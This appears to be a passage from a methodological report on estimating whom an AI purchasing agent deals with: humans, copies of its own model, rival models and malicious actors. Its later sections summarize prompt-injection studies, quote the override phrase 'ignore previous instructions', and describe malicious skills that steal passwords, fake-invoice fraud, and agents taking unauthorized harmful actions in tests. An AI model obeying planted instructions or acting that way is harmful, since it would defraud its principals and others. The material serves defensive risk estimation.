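Li chose the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 by convention, not from accounts of known status. These thresholds may be too strict for agents that don't post at every check. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts at half of its checks has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though nobody interferes with it. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to fall below 0.5.

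Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is acting on its own either. The median account in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that checks in every four hours makes only six checks a day. Many of these accounts must therefore have followed some other schedule, and some may have been simple scripts. A script that posts a prepared text every two hours would count as autonomous. Conversely, a person may tell an agent when to post but let the language model write the content. Neither percentage can therefore be used as the share of humans or of language models among an agent's partners.

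Only 17.6% of the 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented had enough posts to classify. If the other 46,094 could belong to either group, the autonomous share of all accounts is between 3% and 90%. The 90% figure also counts the unclear accounts as autonomous. Li also found different autonomous shares in shorter windows of about three days, with 9.2% just before and during the shutdown and 47.9% just after it.

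Li also looked for signs of human direction in the posts themselves, such as advertising or phrases that report a finished task. These signs were almost unrelated to timing (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04). The account owners' profiles were just as weakly related to timing. Li concludes that each signal captures a different side of human influence, but the result could also mean that one or more of the signals don't measure human influence at all.

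The method may work better where an estimator knows the agents' schedule for checking messages. The manufacturer could ask a few suppliers when their sales agents check for messages and which replies a person wrote, then use those cases to set the thresholds.

### From platform counts to encounter shares

The following procedure turns a platform's records into shares of encounters. The calculation does not use registrations, though they can serve as a list of agents to sample.

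1. *Group the records into encounters.* Use the same rule as for the agent's own log, and include failed negotiations if the platform records them.
2. *Drop self-dealing.* Remove encounters in which an account deals with itself, or in which all the money returns to where it came from.
3. *Merge accounts by owner.* Two accounts with the same owner are not partners, for the same reason that an agent's helpers are not. Their dealings with outsiders still count, however many accounts the owner has. Where the evidence of common ownership is weak, set the encounters aside as disputed.
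4. *Count the active parties.* Count the owners who had at least one encounter with an outsider during the period, and check how much of the total the largest few account for. If a handful dominate, the interval should come from resampling whole owners.
5. *Classify the partners and report bounds.* Calculate each share once with the disputed and unidentified cases assigned so as to make it as low as possible, and once so as to make it as high as possible.

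Suppose a marketplace for parts has 100,000 encounters in a quarter (all numbers are illustrative). The estimator finds that 30,000 are self-dealing and 45,000 are disputed, and that language models are the sellers in all 75,000. The remaining 25,000 are between accounts with no known link. Language models are the sellers in 15,000 of these, humans are the sellers in 5,000, and the sellers in the other 5,000 are unidentified.

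The share of language models among sellers is lowest, at 60% (15,000 of 25,000), if all the disputed encounters are self-dealing and all the unidentified sellers are human. It is highest, at 93% (65,000 of 70,000), if all the disputed encounters are genuine and all the unidentified sellers are language models. The uncleaned records would have given a narrower range, 90% to 95%, that leaves out most of the possible values. The true share could still fall outside the cleaned range if the estimator failed to detect some ownership links.

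These shares describe the marketplace's average buyer, and the purchasing agent may choose different sellers. The range matters more if the agent uses the marketplace often, which can be checked in the agent's log. If 2% of the agent's encounters take place there, the difference between 60% and 93% changes the language-model share of its whole partner mix by less than one percentage point. If half do, the share changes by 16 points, which is enough to justify asking the marketplace who owns the disputed accounts.

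## Estimating own copies and rival models from market shares

Logs and platform records rarely show which model a partner runs on, so an estimator can try to use market shares to divide the 10% of the purchasing agent's encounters that are with language models into encounters with copies of its own model and encounters with rival models. Finding a share that applies to these agents is hard, since figures for Anthropic's share in autumn 2026 range from 5.5% to about 49%.

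### Random matching

Let s be a model's share of all agents, weighted by the number of encounters each agent has. If agents meet at random, a fraction s of an agent's encounters with AI agents are with its own copies. If s is 0.3 for the purchasing agent's model, the 10% of its encounters that are with AI agents divide into 3% with its own copies and 7% with other models.

The weighting can change s considerably. If a model runs one agent in ten, but each of those agents has five times as many encounters as each of the others, its weighted share is 0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or 36%.

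A marketplace operator may instead want to know how often any two agents match. Take a market of four models with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both agents run on the first model with probability 0.4 × 0.4, and the same reasoning applies to the others, so the chance of a match is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

Economists use this sum of squared shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. The index averages over all agents, so it is the wrong number for the developer of one agent. In this market, an agent on the largest model meets copies of itself in 40% of its encounters with AI agents, and an agent on the smallest does in 10%.

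Buyers mostly meet sellers, so the purchasing agent needs its model's share among suppliers' sales agents, not among purchasing agents. The chance that a random buyer and a random seller use the same model is the sum over models of (share among buyers × share among sellers). If the four shares above describe the buyers and the sellers have them in reverse order, the chance of a match falls from 30% to 20%.

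### Assortment

Agents don't meet entirely at random. *Assortment* is the tendency of agents to meet their own kind more often than chance would give. A simple way to include it is to assume that a fraction a of an agent's encounters with AI agents are certain to be with own copies, while the rest are random:

own-copy share = a + (1 − a) × s.

With s at 0.3 and a at 0.2, own copies make up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, or 44%, of encounters with AI agents. Assortment matters most for models with small market shares. With s at 0.05 and the same a, the figure is 24%, nearly five times the market share.

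Where an estimator knows the model behind a sample of partners, the formula also works backwards:

a = (observed own-copy share − s) / (1 − s).

The result is negative if agents meet their own kind less often than chance would give.

One source of assortment is a firm's use of a single supplier. Two employees' assistants that arrange a meeting count as partners because they act for different people (unlike helper agents within one system), and both probably run on whatever the employer pays for. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks American firms' AI spending, mentions businesses that set company-wide default models to save money. A marketplace's default has a similar effect, because many sellers who get a ready-made sales agent from the marketplace will keep the model it comes with.

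Model preferences also vary by industry. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic first became popular with engineers and other early adopters. A software firm's agent that dealt mainly with other software firms would therefore have met Claude, Anthropic's model, more often than one would expect from Claude's overall market share.

Differences between departments reduce assortment. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, describes companies where engineers prefer one model, the sales team uses another, and the company pays for both. A purchasing department's agent deals with other firms' sales teams, so if departments have different favorites, it may meet fewer copies of itself than it would by chance. Early in 2026, 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, double the share a year before. Kharazian adds that some may only be trying out a second vendor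 before settling on one.

The assortment a depends on which market the share s is measured in. If a model accounts for 30% of the worldwide market and 60% of the agents in the parts trade, then a is 0.43 when s is the worldwide share and zero when s is the trade share. An estimator who takes s from the trade and then adds assortment because the industry favors that model counts the same effect twice.

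The value of *a* also varies by model. Among the AI-reviewed pull requests described earlier, Copilot reviewed nearly all of its own, while Claude Code reviewed hardly any of its own.

### What the published shares measure

Published market shares are based on users' visits, revenue, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or paying firms. None of these is a count of encounters between agents, and most of the publishers have a commercial interest in the subject.

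Figures on consumer use are the easiest to find. Graphite, a marketing agency, counts visits to assistants' websites and sessions in their mobile apps. For July to September 2026, it attributed 81.4% of this traffic to ChatGPT, 6.8% to Claude and 5% to Google's Gemini, according to iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, the estimates come from Similarweb, which sells such data, and Graphite sells services that help companies appear in search results and AI answers.

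Similarweb's own data also produce a very different ranking. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) counts only September browser visits and gives ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%. ChatGPT had 5.9 billion browser visits that month, compared with 61.35 billion on Graphite's count, which includes apps, so leaving out apps removes about nine tenths of its use. Most of this use involves no partner, since a person chatting with ChatGPT is its principal.

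The two largest developers are much closer in revenue. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, a figure from the Financial Times, and that Anthropic's prospectus reports $16.3 billion for the first half. If OpenAI's revenue grew over the year, it earned less than $17.5 billion in that half, so Anthropic had more than 48% of the two companies' combined revenue. But a dollar of revenue doesn't always represent the same amount of use. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from metered use, whereas a flat subscription costs the same however often the customer's agent interacts with others.

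Surveys of large firms come mainly from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), which invests in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32% of production use, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. a16z, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. Each investor ranked a company it had invested in first, but both surveys could be accurate because Menlo Ventures measured use and a16z measured spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers of very large companies, who expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google to have 18% each.

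Business subscriptions reverse the order, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dividing each vendor's percentage by the total of 91.7 gives rough shares of 49% for Anthropic, 44% for OpenAI and 7% for SpaceXAI.

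These figures count each firm once, even though 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian himself sometimes questions the measure's value because so many firms now pay for several models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Ramp sells tools for managing AI spending and a router that chooses between models. It also shares several investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

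OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, publishes counts of requests and tokens. In the week of 19 October 2026, DeepSeek received 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7% and Anthropic 5.5%. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic appears smaller in tokens, as OpenAI's most used model, GPT-6 Luna, processed 9 trillion in a week and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 processed 8.2 trillion. A few long coding tasks can use as many tokens as thousands of short negotiations. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, as only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that buy AI used any such routing platform in August.

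The table shows the own-copy shares these figures imply if agents are matched at random and each developer counts as a single model. The last column is the sum of squared shares.

| Measure in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Chance that two agents match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sessions, web and apps (Graphite) | 81% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Assistant visits, browser only (Similarweb) | 56% | 10% | 0.39 |
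| Expected share at large firms (a16z) | 53% | 18% | 0.35 |
| First-half revenue, these two companies only | under 52% | over 48% | about 0.50 |
| Business subscriptions, rescaled (Ramp) | 44% | 49% | 0.44 |
| Requests through OpenRouter | 18.5% | 5.5% | 0.16 |

Suppose both versions of the purchasing agent run on Claude. Language models make up 10% of the agent's encounters today, so own copies are 0.6% of the whole partner mix using OpenRouter's figure and 4.9% using Ramp's. Agent A scored 90 with own copies and 60 with rival models in the first illustrative table, so its overall score would be only 1.3 points higher using Ramp's figure than using OpenRouter's.

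In that table's later mix, language models make up 55% of encounters. B scores higher than A with OpenRouter's share (72.5 to 66.4), but A scores higher with Ramp's (73.6 to 71.3).

### Choosing a measure

The best basis for estimating s would be a count of sessions in which an agent deals with someone. DataDome's count of requests from agentic browsers is closer to this than most measures, and it shows how much can be missing from the others. Meta's Muse made a third of those requests in September, yet Meta is in neither list of leading assistants.

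Token shares are a poor substitute for shares of autonomous agents because token use follows office work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026, written with Kharazian) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of their card transactions. If agents ran evenly around the clock, Sunday's share of tokens would be 14.3%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern can't prove this, because an agent that negotiates with sales representatives would also be less active on Sundays.

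That office work is mostly programming. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. These teams probably run more agents that deal with outsiders, and Kharazian expects them to prefer cheap, fast models to the most capable ones. A developer's share of all business spending may therefore be a poor estimate of its share of sales agents.

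Consumer figures are more relevant for an agent that serves shoppers, such as a retailer's customer-service agent, because shoppers' assistants may contact it. Even so, ChatGPT's share depends on which activity is measured. It had 81.4% of sessions but only 60% of the visits that assistants referred to other websites in July, according to Search Engine Journal.

The manufacturer can often do better by asking its suppliers which model their sales agents use. If 15 of 50 randomly chosen sales agents run on the same model as the purchasing agent, the 95% interval for the own-copy share is 19% to 44%. That interval is wide but narrower than the range in the table, and it already accounts for any assortment in whom the manufacturer trades with. The answers need a date because shares can change quickly. Anthropic's share of firms on Ramp rose from 7.9% in April 2025 to 34.4% a year later.

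### Why a product name is not enough

A supplier may answer with the name of a product rather than a model, and many products run on models from other companies. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion annualized revenue in 2025, according to a VentureBeat estimate cited by Freedom Bunker. According to Anthropic's prospectus, two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of that year's revenue. Agents sold under three names may therefore all be copies of one Claude model, and an estimator who sorts partners by product would count too many rivals.

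The opposite error is also possible, because one product can use several models. A router sends each request to a model according to price, difficulty or availability. A supplier's sales agent might answer routine questions with a small model and use a larger one for the final offer. Under the rule for encounters that change hands, the model that set the final terms determines the class. If the router doesn't record which model that was, the estimator can only apply the router's average proportions. A supplier that uses the purchasing agent's model for 30% of its final offers then contributes 0.3 of an own copy per encounter.

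Some models have undisclosed developers. "Space Bunny Alpha", listed under the author name "stealth", ranked third in tokens processed on OpenRouter over thirty days. It could be an unreleased version of a familiar model.

Frequent releases split usage even within a single product line. In the week of 19 October, the April, July, September and October releases of DeepSeek's Flash model each received between 191 and 225 million requests of about 10,000 tokens on OpenRouter. Two agents picked at random from this group would run on the same release only about a quarter of the time. The newest release can also spread quickly. In another seven-day count, the October release processed nearly five times as many tokens as in the week before, while the September release processed 41% fewer.

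In a 2026 data insight, Epoch AI, a research organization, measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index, which combines results from over 50 benchmarks. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. Epoch AI counted even tiny improvements as a change of leader, so some leads would be longer under a stricter rule. The median doesn't measure how long customers keep a model. But it suggests that firms that want the best model have reason to switch several times a year, and most won't switch on the same day.

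Suppose, for illustration, that one developer's models run 30% of suppliers' sales agents. The developer releases a new model every seven weeks, and the purchasing agent always runs on the newest. Each supplier upgrades to the newest model once every 28 weeks, on dates spread evenly over that period. Averaged over time, only one in eight of those sales agents runs the newest release. The purchasing agent therefore meets an exact copy in under 4% of its encounters with AI agents, well below the developer's 30% share.

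### Project Deal and models from the same developer

Whether such distinctions matter depends on how differently the models behave. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market for employees' belongings, run in December 2025, in which the company tested two of its own models against each other. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting the employees.

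The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. One of the all-Opus versions was the real market, in which people exchanged the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The employer supplied every agent in this market, so all the partners were Claude models, whatever Claude's share elsewhere. In the mixed versions, an Opus agent met copies of itself in only about half of its encounters, though counting by developer would have given 100%.

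The other half were weaker negotiators. In the mixed versions, the same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the same items across all four versions. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

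Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. This $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because the two groups of deals involved different items. The same-item estimates are more reliable, though Anthropic concedes that Opus may have picked better opportunities, which would inflate them too. The traders were also colleagues, and some had told their agents to be nice, so the gap might be different for firms with more money at stake.

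An evaluator who tests an Opus-based purchasing agent only against itself shouldn't use that score for every supplier that runs on Claude. Encounters with other Claude models need a separate test score. Suppose 10% of the purchasing agent's encounters are with language models, 30% of sales agents run on Claude, and a third of those use the same Opus release. Then 1% of the purchasing agent's encounters are with its own copies, 2% are with other Claude models, and 7% are with rival models.

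User complaints won't reveal a mistake in these estimates. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, and people rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

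## Estimating the share of malicious actors

Market shares don't help estimate how common malicious actors are, since nobody publishes the share of sales agents that fraudsters run. Random samples of the agent's log also work poorly. Malicious actors are rare, so a sample may contain none, and they pose as honest partners, so people may mislabel any it does contain. They also choose whom to approach, so a share measured for one agent may be far off for another.

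### When a sample contains no cases

Suppose the manufacturer checks n randomly chosen encounters and finds no malicious partner. If the true share is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. If the manufacturer finds none in 3,000 encounters, the limit is about 0.1%. One malicious partner in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

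The rule assumes that the people checking recognize every malicious partner. If they recognize only 30%, as the detector does in the illustrative table of confusion rates, the limit becomes 3/(0.3 × n), or 0.33% for 3,000 encounters. The rule also assumes that encounters are independent. If the 3,000 encounters involve only 300 suppliers, each either honest or not, the sample contains only 300 independent cases, and up to 1% of suppliers could be malicious.

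Even a small share of malicious partners matters when an agent has many encounters. If p is the malicious share, the chance of meeting at least one malicious partner in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, this chance is 63% for 1,000 encounters and almost 100% for the 10,000 that the purchasing agent has in an illustrative quarter. Keeping the chance below 5% for the quarter would require a share under about one in 195,000. Confirming a share that low would require checking nearly 600,000 encounters without finding a malicious partner.

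Attackers often strike in bursts, which makes incidents less frequent but larger. If 0.1% of encounters are malicious, the chance of meeting at least one in 1,000 encounters is 63% when they occur independently, but about 10% when they always come in groups of ten.

Labelling a random sample means spending most of the effort on honest partners. It takes less work to run an automated detector over every encounter and have people check everything it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 10,000 encounters and people confirm that 40 of those are malicious. They also check 1,000 of the 9,800 unflagged encounters and find no malicious ones, so up to 0.3% of the unflagged encounters, or about 29, could be malicious. The malicious share of all encounters is then between 0.4% and 0.7%. Some frauds can only be detected once the goods fail to arrive, so the manufacturer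 should run this check a few months after the orders.

### What the bad-bot figures count

The best-known figures on malicious automation come from Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), which puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025 and bad bots at 40%. Both figures are shares of all the traffic that Thales observed. The report's chart divides this traffic into 47% human, 40% bad bots and 13% good bots, and Thales' website describes the 40% as a percentage of internet traffic. However, the report's text introduces the 40% with "Of that", as if it were a share of bot traffic, which would make bad bots only 21% of all traffic. IET's *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic* repeats this wording.

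In *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age* (Chang, 2026), a Thales vice president concludes that two-fifths of internet traffic is actively malicious. This is true only under the company's broad definition of a bad bot, which includes programs that copy data from websites or buy up scarce goods for resale. A competitor's program that collects a supplier's prices every minute may count as a bad bot without trying to defraud anyone. AI fetchers, which retrieve pages in response to a user's prompt, triggered Thales' bad-bot rules in 10.8% of sessions, so an honest purchasing agent could also be counted as a bad bot.

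Like other traffic figures, the 40% measures activity on websites rather than encounters. In one attack on a health insurer, bots requested so many passcodes by text message that the charges reached about $300,000 in 20 days. Each request adds to bad-bot traffic, even though a single group may have sent them all.

Thales also reports that the AI-driven attacks it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day. The company notes that it expanded its coverage of AI bots in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect better detection.

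### Hostile posts on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,312,238 posts and about 6.7 million comments from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, between 27 January and 9 March 2026. Of these, 131,657 posts (10.0%) and 72,342 comments (1.1%) were flagged as spam. The combined share is 2.5% because comments far outnumber posts. An agent that mainly reads new posts would therefore see about four times as much spam as the combined share suggests.

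*Prompt injection*, the use of hidden or planted instructions to try to make an agent do something its principal didn't ask for, is a better measure of malice than spam, since an agent that posts the same advertisement a hundred times may not be trying to cheat anyone. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, searched 2,615,098 posts from the forum's first 78 days for 11 text patterns typical of such instructions. They found matches in 9,247 posts (0.35%), written by 1,746 of the 175,886 agents that had posted (1.0%).

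The share of posts that are flagged is the better guide to what a reader sees. An agent that read 150 randomly chosen posts a day would see at least one flagged post on about 41% of days.

The 0.35% figure could still be too high or too low. One of the patterns is "curl -X", a command that programmers use to send web requests, so a harmless technical post can match. Gautam and colleagues didn't measure the error rates of their patterns. If the patterns match 0.35% of harmless posts, the usual correction for detector error reduces the estimated share of injections to zero. On the other hand, an attacker who words the instructions differently escapes all 11 patterns.

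### Planted instructions on the open web

Prompt injection is much rarer on ordinary web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

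The paper's total is higher, at 15,387, because it includes 3,312 injections from targeted searches of two other databases. Dividing that total by 1.2 billion addresses would overstate how common injections are.

In the full collection, at most 11% of the injections are meant to promote a product, source or person (1,521), make the agent run harmful commands (157) or obtain confidential information (13). This share is an upper limit because some injections have several labels. The largest group, with 8,469, consists of instructions to produce useless output such as random numbers, which may be vandalism or a defence against scrapers. The collection also has 4,093 injections meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and 3,096 meant to expose visitors as bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its answer.

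The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarized pages that contained them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. More is at stake when an agent can make payments than when it only writes summaries, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the purchasing agent without a separate test.

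Google ran a similar search over several monthly editions of Common Crawl, which omits most social media sites, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no absolute numbers, so it is unclear whether the increase was due to chance. A rise from 25 cases to 33 might be, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 almost certainly would not. Google found little sophistication, and many of the injections were pranks or experiments by website owners. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but it found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

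Searches for known phrases miss new wordings, so the counts are probably too low. The counts also weight every page equally, although an agent visits some pages far more than others. The manufacturer can avoid this by running the same search on the pages in its agent's log and counting each page once for every time the agent opened it.

### Malicious add-ons

Agents can also meet malicious actors through *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. A skill usually runs with all the user's privileges, so a malicious publisher can steal passwords or take control of the agent. Each installation can count as one encounter with the skill's publisher.

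In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 98,380 skills from two public registries in stages. Automated checks of the text and code flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated test environments with fake passwords as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original set. An earlier study that looked only for risky patterns flagged 26.1% of skills, about 160 times that share, because it couldn't distinguish malice from careless programming.

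The 0.16% is probably somewhat low, since the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that passed the first check. Even if someone checked 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, the upper limit of 3/n would still allow for up to about 94 missed cases. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a different detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills in seven registries. Manual review confirmed 400 of the flagged skills, or 0.27% of all the skills.

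The share of malicious skills can be much higher in a single registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of that registry. If an agent installed 20 skills at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 3% if 0.16% of skills were malicious, but 99% if 20% were.

Both calculations assume that the agent picks skills at random and that the malicious ones are independent, but neither assumption is likely to hold. A single actor published 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of the pattern in 703 malicious ClawHub skills to a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only 76 confirmed cases from the same registry, but its researchers didn't have time to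 review every flagged skill. They also found that attackers republish the same skill under new names. One deletion or mass upload can therefore suddenly change the malicious share of listings, while the share of installations may barely change. An estimator should weight skills by number of installations, and count publishers as well as skills.

### Decoy servers

Security researchers also set up *honeypots*, decoy servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that identify the AI model behind an attack. One imitates a service that holds access keys. Visitors must name their model and write a short text, such as a record of the change they intend to make, before the service releases the keys. The researchers compare the wording with samples from known models.

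In tests with 15 models, this method identified the right one about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still revealed something through their writing.

A honeypot can show which models attackers use and whether attacks are becoming more common. But it has no honest visitors to compare the attackers with, so it can't be used to estimate what share of an ordinary agent's partners are malicious. Attackers may also avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognized open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed what to look for, and in 19% without the list.

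The manufacturer could adapt the idea by setting up a decoy purchasing agent with its own mailbox and never letting it order anything. Any invoice that arrives there would be an error or a fraud. The monthly number of invoices would show whether attackers are looking for purchasing agents, although the real agent may attract more attackers because suppliers know its address.

### Why a share does not transfer between agents

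Attackers prefer targets that are easy to exploit or that control money. Chang reports that financial services received 24% of the bot attacks Thales recorded in 2025, while sports received 0.1%. These percentages show how attacks are distributed among industries, but estimating the share of malicious actors in one industry requires the percentage of its traffic that is malicious. Bad bots make up 62% of traffic in telecommunications, the highest share of any industry, and 24% in the lowest. Vendors, which each see mainly their own customers, also disagree about the main target. Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) names commerce instead of finance.

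Attackers also adapt their methods to the kind of agent. Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions aimed at search agents mostly promote products or websites, while those aimed at hiring software promote job candidates. Customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data and transactions, are the main targets of attempts to extract secrets or run harmful commands. A share measured for a search agent would therefore be a poor estimate for the purchasing agent, even if both visited the same websites.

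The malicious share can change quickly when attacks become profitable. An attack is profitable if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a fake invoice costs $2 to produce and send, and brings in $1,000 if the agent pays it (illustrative numbers). If the agent pays one fake invoice in 1,000, the fraudster loses an average of $1 per attempt. If somebody publishes a wording that fools the agent one time in 50, each attempt earns an average of $18, which gives the fraudster a strong reason to send thousands. The malicious share can then rise from almost zero within days, even though the number of fraudsters hasn't changed.

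Google expects attacks to increase because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. An estimate of the malicious share should therefore be dated, and it should expire when someone discloses a weakness in the agent or when the agent gains new powers, such as a higher spending limit. If the manufacturer has to use a figure from another agent, that agent should have similar access to money and be about as easy to find and deceive.

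The weighted score formula treats an agent's share of malicious partners and its score against them as separate inputs, but an agent with a low score against malicious partners attracts more attackers. Two agents in the same market may therefore need different values for the malicious share.

### A range, a worst case or a single number

These problems, and the fact that one successful attack can cost more than thousands of good deals earn, make a strong case for not using a frequency at all. An evaluator can instead test the agent against an attacker who keeps trying new approaches. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that revise their instructions after each failure. Such a test measures how often attacks succeed, and the evaluator can run it without knowing how many attackers there are. It may be worth running even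 where fraudsters are scarce, because in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, agents without a malicious operator also took harmful actions that nobody had authorized.

But a worst case doesn't tell the manufacturer how much to spend on protection. For that, it needs an expected loss:

expected loss = encounters × malicious share × chance that an attack succeeds × average loss per success.

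Suppose the purchasing agent has 40,000 encounters a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $20,000 (illustrative numbers). If 0.1% of encounters are with malicious actors, the expected loss is $16,000 a year. If 1% are, it is $160,000. Anywhere in that range, a safeguard that stops every attack is worth buying at $10,000 a year and too expensive at $200,000. The manufacturer needs a better estimate of the share only if the safeguard's price is between $16,000 and $160,000 a year.

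A range is often enough to rank agents too. In the first illustrative table, agent A scored 20 against malicious actors and agent B scored 50, but A had the better average under today's mix. If the malicious share grows and the other shares shrink in proportion, A stays ahead until malicious actors make up about 16% of encounters. If attackers target only A because of its weakness, and B's malicious share stays at 1%, A stays ahead until they make up about 11% of A's encounters. Both thresholds are far above the 1% in the table, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know whether the true share is 0.1% or 1%.

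This comparison works only if the scores reflect the size of the losses. On a scale from 0 to 100, a fraud that costs $500 and one that costs $500,000 may both score zero. The manufacturer can limit this problem by requiring a person to approve any payment that exceeds a fixed amount or goes to a new bank account. This reduces the largest possible loss, whatever the share of fraudsters.

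## Projecting the mix as agents become common

A partner mix goes out of date as people and firms hand more of their dealings to agents. The manufacturer may keep its purchasing agent for several years, so it needs a rough idea of whom the agent will deal with in 2028 as well as today. Overall growth figures for agents are a poor guide because they combine separate changes among buyers and sellers.

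### Adoption on two sides

Suppose the buyer is an agent in fraction a of encounters, the seller is an agent in fraction b, and buyers and sellers meet at random. Then both parties are agents in a × b of encounters.

| Agents' share on each side | Both parties are agents | One party is an agent | Neither is | Agents among a buying agent's partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 5% |
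| 22% | 4.8% | 34.3% | 60.8% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

When the share of buyers who use agents, a, and the share of suppliers who do, b, both rise from 5% to 50%, encounters between two agents become a hundred times as common. A purchasing agent is always one of the two parties, so the share of agents among its partners is b, which rises only tenfold. For a supplier's sales agent, that share is a.

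Shoppers and retailers can adopt agents at very different speeds. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), the software company Salesforce found that 8% of consumers had let AI make a purchase for them, and estimated that one retailer in three would have a shopping agent on its site in the last week of November. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a shopper's agent would meet a retailer's agent at a third of shops, while a retailer's agent would meet a shopper's agent in at most 8% of encounters. Both figures are probably too high for estimating the mix, because the 8% includes people who have let AI buy for them only once, and many retailers' agents only recommend products at fixed list prices, which makes them scripted bots.

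### An earlier case in futures trading

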